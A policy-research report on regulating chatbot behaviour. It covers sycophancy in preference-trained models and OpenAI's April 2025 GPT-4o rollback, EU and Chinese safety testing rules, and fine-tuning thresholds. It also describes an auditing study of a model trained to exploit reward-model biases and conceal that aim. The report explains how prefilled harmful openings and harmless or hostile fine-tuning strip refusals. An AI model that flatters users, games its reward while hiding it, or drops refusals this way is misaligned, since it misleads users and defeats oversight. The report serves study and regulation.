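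A better check is to score answers directly. For questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. When they used best-of-$n$ sampling, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

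Sharma and colleagues also found mixed effects. Biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common during reinforcement learning for Claude 2. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, repeated mistakes and deference to users' wrong answers became less common.

### How much preference training contributes

Sharma and colleagues noticed that sycophancy was present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed. Later studies have variously traced it to pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies disagree partly because they measure two different behaviours.

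Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families, mostly before and after each stage of post-training. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability of each option. They define the gap as the difference in log-probability between the model's own answer and the suggested one, and the push as the amount by which the claim reduces that difference. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

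A model can switch answers if its own answer leads by 1 and the user's claim pushes against it by 2. If training raises the lead to 4 and leaves the push unchanged, the model will keep its answer, although the claim influences it just as much. Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of two to twenty. A legal cap on how often a model changes its answer could therefore favour models that keep their answers even when the user is right. A fair test would include cases in which the model starts out wrong and the user corrects it.

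Every base model already deferred to claims placed before the question, giving more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's, and post-training mostly kept that order. However, when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" during a conversation, base models usually kept their answers, while released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had little confidence in and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. When the user's reply named a wrong alternative, post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly.

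Preference tuning did not always cause this second behaviour. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in most after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, giving in became more common at each stage of post-training. The main tests used small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that answered in single letters, so the percentages are a poor guide to the largest chatbots. The results still show that a rule confined to preference data would miss some of the causes.

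Such tests also don't capture everything people mean by flattery. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five ways researchers measure sycophancy and found that existing work doesn't check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy. A classifier that read only the text identified the correct kind 57.8% of the time, while the model's internal activity separated the three kinds perfectly. Someone with black-box access may therefore see that a chatbot is flattering users without knowing which fix would work.

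### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

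OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, was more specific. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

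A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction one point above agreement, while users' ratings score agreement two points above a correction. If the ratings carry 30% of the weight, the correction scores 0.1 points higher overall, but at 40%, agreement scores 0.2 points higher. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes the actual weights.

Thumbs-up ratings also differ from ordinary annotation because the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes rewards more sycophantic, since people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that confirm it. An independent annotator might know that the tenant was wrong about the deadline.

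Before OpenAI released the new version of GPT-4o, its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users, and those given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in its release process measured it. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

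The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to a few testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision. Its A/B tests measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to earn good ratings by agreeing with people would therefore do well in both training and the A/B tests.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

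OpenAI is the only source for this history. A documentation duty could have made it checkable by requiring a record of each reward signal and its weight, the changes since the previous version, and any tester objections that managers overruled. The sycophancy itself was visible to anyone using ChatGPT, and it contradicted the company's Model Spec, which explicitly discourages it.

### What the European Code requires in a specification

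The GPAI Code turns documents like the Model Spec into something a regulator can ask for. Measure 7.1 of its Safety and Security Chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk, and companies that sign the Code commit to describing how they intend such a model to behave. The description goes into the Model Report they send to the AI Office. It must cover:

- the principles the model should follow;
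- how the model should prioritise different kinds of principles and instructions;
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions;
- the system prompt.

The measure doesn't settle how detailed these descriptions must be. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research non-profit GovAI, infers the answer from the measure's purpose. In Chan's reading, the specification exists to help the AI Office judge whether a developer's safeguards suit the systemic risks of its model. Chan turns this into a rubric with four criteria:

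| The specification should... | Example or evidence to check |
|---|---|
| Include every intended behaviour that could significantly affect systemic risk | Advertisements or test results that suggest an intention missing from the document |
| State principles in enough detail to show their effect on that risk | Whether a ban on help with chemical weapons also covers general facts about them |
| Explain how the model should handle significant conflicts | Honesty against withholding bomb-making instructions; a user's instructions against ones hidden in a web page |
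| Include the system prompts for all the developer's own products that use the model | Prompts that outsiders have extracted and that differ from those submitted |

The third criterion keeps the work manageable. Chan counted more than 800 pairs of principles in OpenAI's Model Spec that could conflict, and few of those conflicts matter for systemic risk. The fourth criterion matters because prompts differ between products. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt includes an instruction to take a non-partisan view of certain political questions, but its prompt for outside developers does not.

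This is Chan's interpretation, not guidance from the AI Office. If the office adopted it, it might ask a developer that tested its model for sycophancy why it left the subject out of its specification, because the test suggests an intention. But the developer might not have to show that the model passed. Chan argues in a second piece, *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, that signatories' duty to document how well a model follows its specification probably covers only behaviour related to systemic risks. Those risks include harmful manipulation, so the duty might cover a chatbot that encouraged delusions in many users, but probably not one that agreed with tenants about deadlines.

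The public may not see the specification either. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what signatories send to the AI Office. When Chan wrote, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published model specifications, though Google DeepMind had published an older set of rules that may no longer apply.

### Testing a model against its specification

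A specification gives an outside evaluator a standard that the developer has already accepted. If the standard is that a chatbot should not change its account of the facts to please a user, an evaluator with only black-box access can test it by asking the tenant's question neutrally, asking it again with a mistaken belief included, and objecting after a correct answer.

The specification usually omits how many failures the developer would tolerate and what reward the developer used. Some specifications are also hard to turn into tests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules with cultivating good judgement, which Anthropic generally favours. Relying on judgement may help the model in situations nobody foresaw, but two reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether the model passed.

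Anthropic has tried to test such a document anyway. *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an AI investigator that creates situations in which the constitution calls for something different from what a generic well-behaved model would do. The test scores each conversation from −3, a clear violation, to +3. Ordinary competence scores 0, so a model can't do well merely by being polite.

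Three other studies measured how often models follow published specifications. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write test prompts and judge the answers. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reported OpenAI's own results. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), written by employees of the company Confidential Core AI, tested each rule with four prompts, ranging from a direct request to adversarial pressure.

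| Study | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Models followed their own company's document in 82% of tests for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google | The researchers chose prompts to produce a mix of good and bad answers |
| Guo and Wolfe | GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87% | Fewer than three prompts per clause; GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader |
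| Rhodes and Singer | GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the hard constraints tested from OpenAI's document; two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of those from Anthropic's | A model's overall compliance score varied by up to 22 points between judges |

GPT-4o's two results look contradictory because the studies counted different things. Guo and Wolfe used everyday prompts and counted compliant answers. Rhodes and Singer used some hostile prompts and counted broken rules. They also left out the rules they could test only by requesting prohibited content, and models tend to follow those rules most reliably. Counting broken rules instead of compliant answers can make a large difference by itself. If a model complies with 72% of prompts and its lapses are independent, it will break 73% of rules at least once when each rule is tested four times.

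A specification's wording can also produce misleading failures. OpenAI's Model Spec told models to respond to emergencies with a disclaimer and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that the AI judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this could save the person's life. Training a model to improve this score might make it less useful in an emergency.

These problems are a reason not to set a legal minimum such as "95% adherence", but the tests are still useful. Rhodes and Singer found that changing the judge altered the scores but not the ranking of models, and Guo and Wolfe recommend comparing models by section instead of relying on the totals. A regulator could require developers to report results for each important clause, along with the test prompts, the judge's identity and the previous version's results. In April 2025, this would have given OpenAI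 a sycophancy score to weigh against its A/B test.

This kind of testing also suits more of the rules in company specifications than in regulations. Rhodes and Singer judged that 68% of the rules in the two companies' documents were ones an AI assistant could obey or break in a single response or action. The share was 25% for financial conduct rules, because those mostly tell firms what to do.

Chan proposes that developers report tests for every behaviour in their specifications, publish results gathered after release and keep a list of serious violations. Chan warns that this could lead developers to write vaguer specifications or leave out behaviour they find hard to achieve. A developer could replace "Do not confirm a user's false belief" with "be supportive and honest", and compliance would rise without any change to the chatbot. If regulators kept earlier versions of the specifications,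 they could at least ask why the wording had changed.

### The attorneys general's letter

US state officials treated sycophancy as a danger to consumers. In a letter dated December 9, 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They cited several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old, and called for robust safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Tech Digest reports that they also demanded third-party safety audits. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* adds that they wanted companies to separate safety decisions from efforts to raise revenue.

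The letter's definition of sycophancy refers to human feedback. In the law firm Fox Rothschild's (2025) summary, a sycophantic model pursues human approval single-mindedly, including by tailoring its responses to exploit human evaluators, whom this report calls annotators. But the coalition's publicised demands concern finished products and how companies are run. A company could test its chatbot, add a warning and hire an auditor without telling anyone how much weight it gives to users' ratings.

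The attorneys general also called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate people. A copy of the letter from the Iowa Attorney General quotes a chatbot telling a user, "No, I'm not roleplaying—and you're not hallucinating this". The label is easier to defend if a company knew that flattery kept people using its product than if flattery was an unnoticed result of training. Records of why a company chose a training reward could therefore matter as much as the chatbot's conversations.

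The coalition asked the companies for meetings and for commitments by January 16, 2026. It does not appear to have published their answers. Gizmodo points out that joint letters of this kind have no legal force, but Inside Investigator reports that this one threatened civil and criminal action. The state lawsuit against OpenAI over its safety claims followed in October 2026.

OpenAI had already changed its specification by the time of the letter. An October 2025 update added guidance on delusional and manic behaviour and a section on respecting users' real-world ties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025). The update changed the company's stated intentions, but only tests could show whether the chatbot's behaviour had changed too.

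### Whether breaking a specification is deception

In US consumer law, a company's statement is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A published model specification could be deceptive in this sense. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour and argues that people need a clear public one. Parents might rely on the Spec when deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT.

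The company's best defence is that a specification describes an aim. Guo and Wolfe call the Model Spec a "north star" and publish failure rates alongside it, so a reader has reason to expect lapses. Few consumers read the document, so it is harder to show that it influenced them. The GPT-4o update would be a weak case on these grounds, because OpenAI had not measured the problem before release and withdrew the update within days.

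A case would be stronger if a company's own tests showed that its chatbot regularly confirmed users' false beliefs, and the company kept advertising that it didn't. An overall compliance rate of 87% would be a weak defence if the rate on the relevant clause of the company's specification were 40%. This gives developers a reason to publish results clause by clause, but also a reason not to run the tests or not to publish a specification. Other state laws that the attorneys general cited, such as duties to warn of risks and not to market defective products, don't depend on what a company has published.

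Promises about process may be easier to enforce than descriptions of behaviour. In May 2025 OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when its A/B tests looked good. If it later released a model over its testers' documented objections because users liked it, an attorney general could argue that the company had broken a specific public promise. Proving this would require the testers' notes and the record of the launch decision, which OpenAI holds.

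## Safety training that is easily lost

A chatbot can follow its developer's specification in every test before release and stop following it after a small change. Suppose a tenant asks how to wreck the landlord's boiler without getting caught, and the chatbot refuses. Safety training may have changed how the model handles such requests from beginning to end, or it may have taught the model little more than to open its reply with an apology. The refusal reads the same in both cases, and the difference appears only when something changes the opening of the reply.

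### A refusal in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues looked for that difference in two families of open models, Llama 2 and Gemma. In each family, they compared a pretrained base model of about 7 billion parameters with the chat version that its developer had then trained for safety. They tested the models on the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful.

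The chat versions refused in stock phrases. Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The researchers then made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. In ordinary text, people who begin by apologising seldom go on to help, and the base models had learned to continue that pattern. Safety training could therefore produce most of its visible effect by changing only the opening of a response.

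To see whether it had, Qi and colleagues gave both versions of each model the same harmful answers, one token at a time. (Tokens are the fragments of text, often whole words, that a model writes one after another.) At each position $k$ they measured how far the two versions' predictions differed:

$$D_k=\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_{\text{safe}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\right]$$

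Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. This is the divergence from RLHF's drift penalty, applied to a single token. In both families it was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once a harmful answer had started, the safe version continued it much as the base version would have.

A little arithmetic shows why ordinary tests miss this. Split a harmful answer $h$ into its opening, $h_1$, and the rest, $h_{>1}$:

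$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Suppose training cuts the probability that a model starts a harmful answer from 0.5 to 0.001, but the probability that it finishes one it has started stays at 0.8. Harmful answers then fall from 40% to 0.08%, a 500-fold reduction that comes entirely from the model starting fewer of them.

Supervised fine-tuning data contains no answers that begin to help with a crime and then refuse, because even careful annotators don't write example answers that way. RLHF doesn't supply them either, because a language model that almost always opens with a refusal produces hardly any half-finished harmful answers for the reward model to penalize.

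Qi and colleagues argue that this explains several seemingly unrelated attacks, because each gets the model past the first words of its answer. Llama 2's chat version gave almost no harmful answers when the researchers simply asked for them. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and when given 40 tokens, 57.0% of the time.

Both models are small and now old. The researchers chose them because they considered the models' safety training the closest available to that of leading commercial systems. Models that reason in writing before answering also have a chance to reconsider, which these two lacked. The percentages are therefore little evidence about today's chatbots, but the explanation still applies wherever training rewards only complete answers that the model was already inclined to write.

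### Training that reaches further into the answer

If the missing examples are the cause, supplying them should help. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal. They trained the model to refuse immediately half the time, and otherwise to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful reply. They also mixed in ordinary requests, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep it useful.

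After this training, Llama 2's chat version continued a harmful answer only 2.8% of the time when given the answer's first five tokens, and 4.5% when given the first 40. It remained about as useful, with its answers beating those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, against 51.8% before. The researchers also tried two other kinds of attack on the same requests. The success rate of one fell from 54.9% to 11.3%, but that of the other fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%. A regulator who saw only the first test, which resembled the training, would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

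Later work has found other ways to extend the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version and measured how strongly each suppressed every token of 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, total suppression was about three times as large with the staged version. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with standard DPO. Even standard DPO therefore had some effect deep in the answer, so "shallow" is better understood as a matter of degree.

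*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also qualifies the original finding. Harmful and harmless answers can still be told apart by the model's internal activity far into the text, and the difference becomes clearer as the harmful text gets longer. The signal is weak in the words of the answer but strong at the special markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn, which the researchers inserted partway through. So a model can continue a harmful answer while its internal activity shows signs of the harm, and a developer could use that signal to interrupt the answer. Someone running their own copy of the model could leave out such a check.

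### What harmless fine-tuning can undo

Companies routinely fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes. Qi and others had already reported that this could weaken refusals even when the new data contained nothing harmful. The 2024 study measured the effect on three everyday tasks, and also tried a method of fine-tuning that penalises changes to the first few tokens of an answer. The table gives the share of HEx-PHI requests that produced harmful answers:

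| Fine-tuning task | Gemma, ordinary method | Llama 2, ordinary method | Llama 2, opening protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Summarising conversations | 2.0% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Writing database queries | 2.8% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

Gemma's safety hardly changed, but Llama 2 lost much of its safety after fine-tuning on two of the tasks and little after fine-tuning on the third. Nobody could have predicted this by reading the training data, since conversation summaries are no more dangerous than arithmetic problems.

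Protecting the opening kept most of the refusals. It barely reduced performance on the first two tasks, though accuracy in mathematics reached only 37.4% instead of 41.7%. It also worked against deliberately hostile fine-tuning. With the ordinary method, six hostile updates raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. But protecting the opening works only if whoever does the fine-tuning uses it. A developer that sells fine-tuning as an online service can impose it on every customer. The deeper safety training described above does not depend on the fine-tuner's cooperation. It reduced the loss of safety from harmless fine-tuning, but hostile fine-tuning could still defeat it.

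### China's pass marks

China has put numbers on safe conduct. GB/T 45654-2025, the companion to its annotation standard, covers generative AI services offered to the public and has been in force since November 2025. CSET's translation gives these figures:

| What the assessor tests | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are safe | At least 2,000 questions on 31 kinds of risk | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers show none of the risks |
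| Whether the model refuses when it should | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether it answers when it should | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

Only the 90% requirement is in the main text. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods. The third test is valuable because it covers subjects such as Chinese history, religion, gender and health, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. A base model that opened every reply with an apology would do well on the first two tests but fail the third.

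A model with shallow safety could pass all three, because the questions test how an answer begins and do not interfere with that beginning. On HEx-PHI, Llama 2's chat version produced harmful answers to at most 1.5% of plain requests, well within a 10% limit, but it continued more than half of the harmful answers that had been started for it. The Chinese question bank covers different risks, including political ones, so the model's actual score could differ. The standard addresses attacks by telling companies to monitor what users type, but it sets no pass mark for how well a model resists them.

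The average can also hide a complete failure on particular risks. The bank needs only 50 questions for each of some of the most serious risks. If it holds 2,000 questions in all, a model could fail every question on four of those risks and still score 90%. The pass mark also doesn't account for repeated attempts. If each harmful request had an independent 10% chance of succeeding, someone who made ten would have a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

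Companies must update the banks at least once a month, which makes the questions harder to memorise. However, the standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. Its test instructions don't require the assessor to use different questions. Even new questions of the same kind would not reveal shallow safety.

The test does work well for detecting lost safety training. On a question bank as hard as HEx-PHI, Llama 2 would have dropped below 90% after being fine-tuned to summarise conversations or write database queries. A company following the standard would arrange new safety assessments after important updates, so it could have caught both drops.

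### Europe's requirement without a number

In the GPAI Code, Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (using prompts that bypass a model's safety training). The Code sets no fixed threshold, and what counts as sufficient depends partly on how the developer releases the model. The measure applies only to models with systemic risk, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that this would mean about 5 to 15 companies.

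Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test their mitigations, including under attack, with techniques that are at least state of the art. Developers must consider whether the mitigations work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented them, and how likely they are to become less effective. They must test a mitigation more thoroughly the more their case for releasing the model depends on it. They then describe each mitigation and its limitations in their report to the AI Office.

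Under this wording, a developer could not rely on a high refusal rate for plain questions, but would have to show what happens when someone tries to defeat the refusals. The required tests would also change as research advances, because a test that was state of the art in 2024 may not be in 2026.

An official applying the Chinese standard only has to count answers, whereas nobody can say in advance what would fail under the Code. Suppose one developer reports that attacks succeeded 5% of the time and another reports 20%. The second may still have the safer model if its attackers were better. The AI Office would have to judge each case on its own evidence, and a developer that disagreed could object that the Code doesn't define "sufficiently".

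China's test gives a clear result but is too easy, while Europe's addresses the right question but could lead two competent assessors to different answers. Adding a pass mark for one attack would not solve this, because developers would train against that attack and could leave the model open to others. Qi and colleagues' deeper training greatly improved results on one attack, but another still succeeded 18% of the time.

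A regulator could instead fix the method of measurement and leave the acceptable result open. Each developer would report the rate of harmful answers to the same set of undisclosed requests under four conditions:

- when the tester simply asks;
- when a harmful answer is already under way;
- when skilled testers attack the model for a fixed period, such as the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations;
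- after fine-tuning on several harmless tasks.

The developer would also have to say, before testing, which results would stop a release. The AI Office could then compare models and versions, and might eventually have enough evidence to set a pass mark for some conditions. The third result would still be the hardest to compare, because it depends on who the testers are.

### Who answers for a modified model

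When a company fine-tunes someone else's model and the refusals weaken, regulators need a rule for who is responsible. The AI Act places most duties on the "provider", usually the company that developed the model and put it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover companies that later modify a model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. Even then, it generally has to document only its own changes. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

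The threshold is very high for fine-tuning. Imagine that a housing charity downloads a model with 70 billion parameters, which the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate allows six operations per parameter for each token, so the original training took:

$$6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(1.5\times10^{13})\approx6.3\times10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

The charity fine-tunes the model on 10,000 of its past advice conversations, each 1,000 tokens long, and goes through them three times. That makes 30 million tokens:

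$$6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(3\times10^{7})\approx1.3\times10^{19}\ \text{operations}$$

This is 0.0002% of the original compute, so the charity would have to do about 167,000 times as much training to cross the threshold. If it did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the guidelines would set the threshold at a third of $10^{23}$ operations for a model without systemic risk, and the charity would still need about 2,600 times as much training to reach it. Larger projects fall short too, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of pretraining compute.

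Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, object that a small amount of training can greatly change behaviour. Responding to the consultation draft, which already contained the one-third figure, they call it "technically incorrect" to assume that fine-tuning on a small dataset is insignificant. They describe an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. Nobody has to assess the new risks, because the organisation is below the threshold and the original provider did not do the fine-tuning and may not know about it.

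The Commission chose a threshold so that small companies would know where they stand without expensive testing, and set it at one third to identify changes large enough to make a model significantly different. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that developers could use fine-tuning to avoid compute thresholds, but it also cites research finding that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. Refusals, however, restrain the use of capabilities that the model already has, which is why so little training can remove them.

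Hacker and Holweg would keep the threshold and add a "consequence scan", a structured check of what could go wrong, adapted from an engineering method for anticipating failures. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan revealed major risks. This would cover the organisation with the hate speech but might miss the charity. Hacker and Holweg expect well-curated, ordinary data to raise few concerns, yet the summaries that weakened Llama 2's refusals were ordinary data. To detect such cases, the scan would need to include a test of the modified model.

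Measuring behaviour directly is hard. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the capability profiles of the original and modified models, and leave the threshold to policymakers. The charity's model could stop refusing to explain how to wreck a boiler without any change in its profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, and suggest adding tendencies to the profile in future work.

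Regulators could also ask companies to get approval for changes before making them. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts plans for future changes to AI in medical devices, though Afdideh and colleagues cite audits showing that submissions often omit the technical details needed to evaluate them. For general-purpose models, Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can put an upper limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will be developed soon, so models would have to be tested after they are changed.

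Such a test need not be a burden. If the charity tested the model with 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, a loss of safety like Llama 2's after fine-tuning on conversation summaries would raise the number of harmful answers from about 5 to about 77. A rise from 5 to 11, like the one after fine-tuning on school mathematics, could be chance, so a larger test would be needed. A rule could require anyone who offers a fine-tuned model to the public to make this comparison, without imposing all of a provider's other obligations on them. The original developer could supply the requests and the tools for judging the answers.

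China's standard already comes close to this, because it applies to whoever offers the service. A Chinese company that fine-tuned somebody else's model and opened it to the public would have to meet the same pass marks as the original developer, however little computing power it had used. Europe also has rules that depend on what a system is used for. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that moving a system into a high-risk area can trigger new duties. But a general advice chatbot that no longer refused harmful requests could stay outside these rules.

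### When anyone can download the model

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for attacks, restrict fine-tuning and withdraw a faulty version. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for other people's copies. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and the evidence above suggests that a determined person can remove it cheaply.

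Since Measure 5.1 takes the release strategy into account, refusals that are sufficient for a hosted model could be insufficient for a downloadable one. A developer planning to publish the weights of a model with systemic risk should assume that some users will remove the refusals, and show that the risk would still be acceptable. It might do so by testing a version with few or no safeguards and finding that it gives little help with, for example, biological weapons. If the help is substantial, better refusals are unlikely to be enough. The developer could filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that later fine-tuning would have to teach the model that material instead of uncovering it. It could also delay publishing the weights, an option the Code mentions.

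Most open models fall outside these requirements. According to the European Commission, providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk may be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, but neither would record how the developer tested the model's refusals. The housing charity could therefore build its service on a model whose developer had no duty to document its safety training. If the charity's own change fell far below the threshold, it would have no duty under the general-purpose model rules to check the result. It could still be liable for harm under other laws. Hacker and Holweg argue that companies that substantially modify a model should count as manufacturers under the EU's revised product liability rules.

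Public weights make the damage easier to investigate. If the charity's chatbot gave dangerous advice, anyone could ask the original model the same question and see whether the fault was there before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues could compare safe and base models token by token only because Meta and Google had published both versions. For a closed model, an outsider would need the developer to provide the base version and the probabilities that both versions assign to each token.

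## What outsiders can verify, and with what access

Anyone can examine a model whose weights are public, but outsiders checking a closed model depend on what its developer lets them see. The developer of the chatbot that advises tenants might give them access to the public chat window, the weights on a computer at its office, or the records of who judged the chatbot's answers. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much difference access makes by planting flaws in models and asking auditors to find them.

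### The case against relying on queries

In their 2024 paper on audits, Casper and colleagues point out that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test more than a tiny fraction. Auditors therefore choose questions they expect to be revealing, and their results depend on that choice. A developer that knows the questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

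An auditor who can only send queries to a chatbot can't test the model separately from the rest of the product. If the chatbot refuses to explain how to wreck a boiler, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter that screens requests before they reach the model. Without switching the filter off, the auditor can't tell which, or predict what would happen if the filter failed.

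An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model most strongly towards a forbidden answer, and can also alter the model's internal activity directly. In image-recognition models, researchers have found that robustness to such internal attacks is a good sign of robustness to ordinary ones.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot is sycophantic and tailors its answers to users' politics. Querying the chatbot can only produce examples for or against this. If a classifier reading the model's internal activity could not tell conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers. In practice, this test will seldom reassure anyone, because a capable model's internal activity almost always reflects what a user has just told it. Finding that information inside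 the model doesn't show that it affects the answers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* views queries more favourably because they work on any kind of model, carry less risk of leaking secrets, and measure what the system does. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than query access.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built a model that tried to get high scores from reward models even where their scoring was wrong, a flaw that comes straight from preference fine-tuning. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate or to answers that end with film recommendations. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. The model also exploited biases that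 were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to its weights and training data all found the hidden objective, using the model's internal activity, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

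The result supports Casper and colleagues, but it can't show how much the weights contributed, because the fourth team lacked both weights and data. The data was also unusually helpful, since it included documents describing the flaw. A real developer's comparisons would show, at most, that annotators often chose the recipe with chocolate. However, the task was also unusually hard because, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out, the biases were fictional and nobody could recognise them from the outputs alone, whereas auditors already know to look for real biases such as a preference for long answers.

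*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a public version of the auditing game model, built from Llama 3.3 70B with DPO in place of reinforcement learning. Before the model was trained to conceal its objective, an automated questioner could get it to confess. After that training, it almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the secret. With the original model, asking it to write the user's next message revealed information about its biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a description of "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Neither method worked on the public version.

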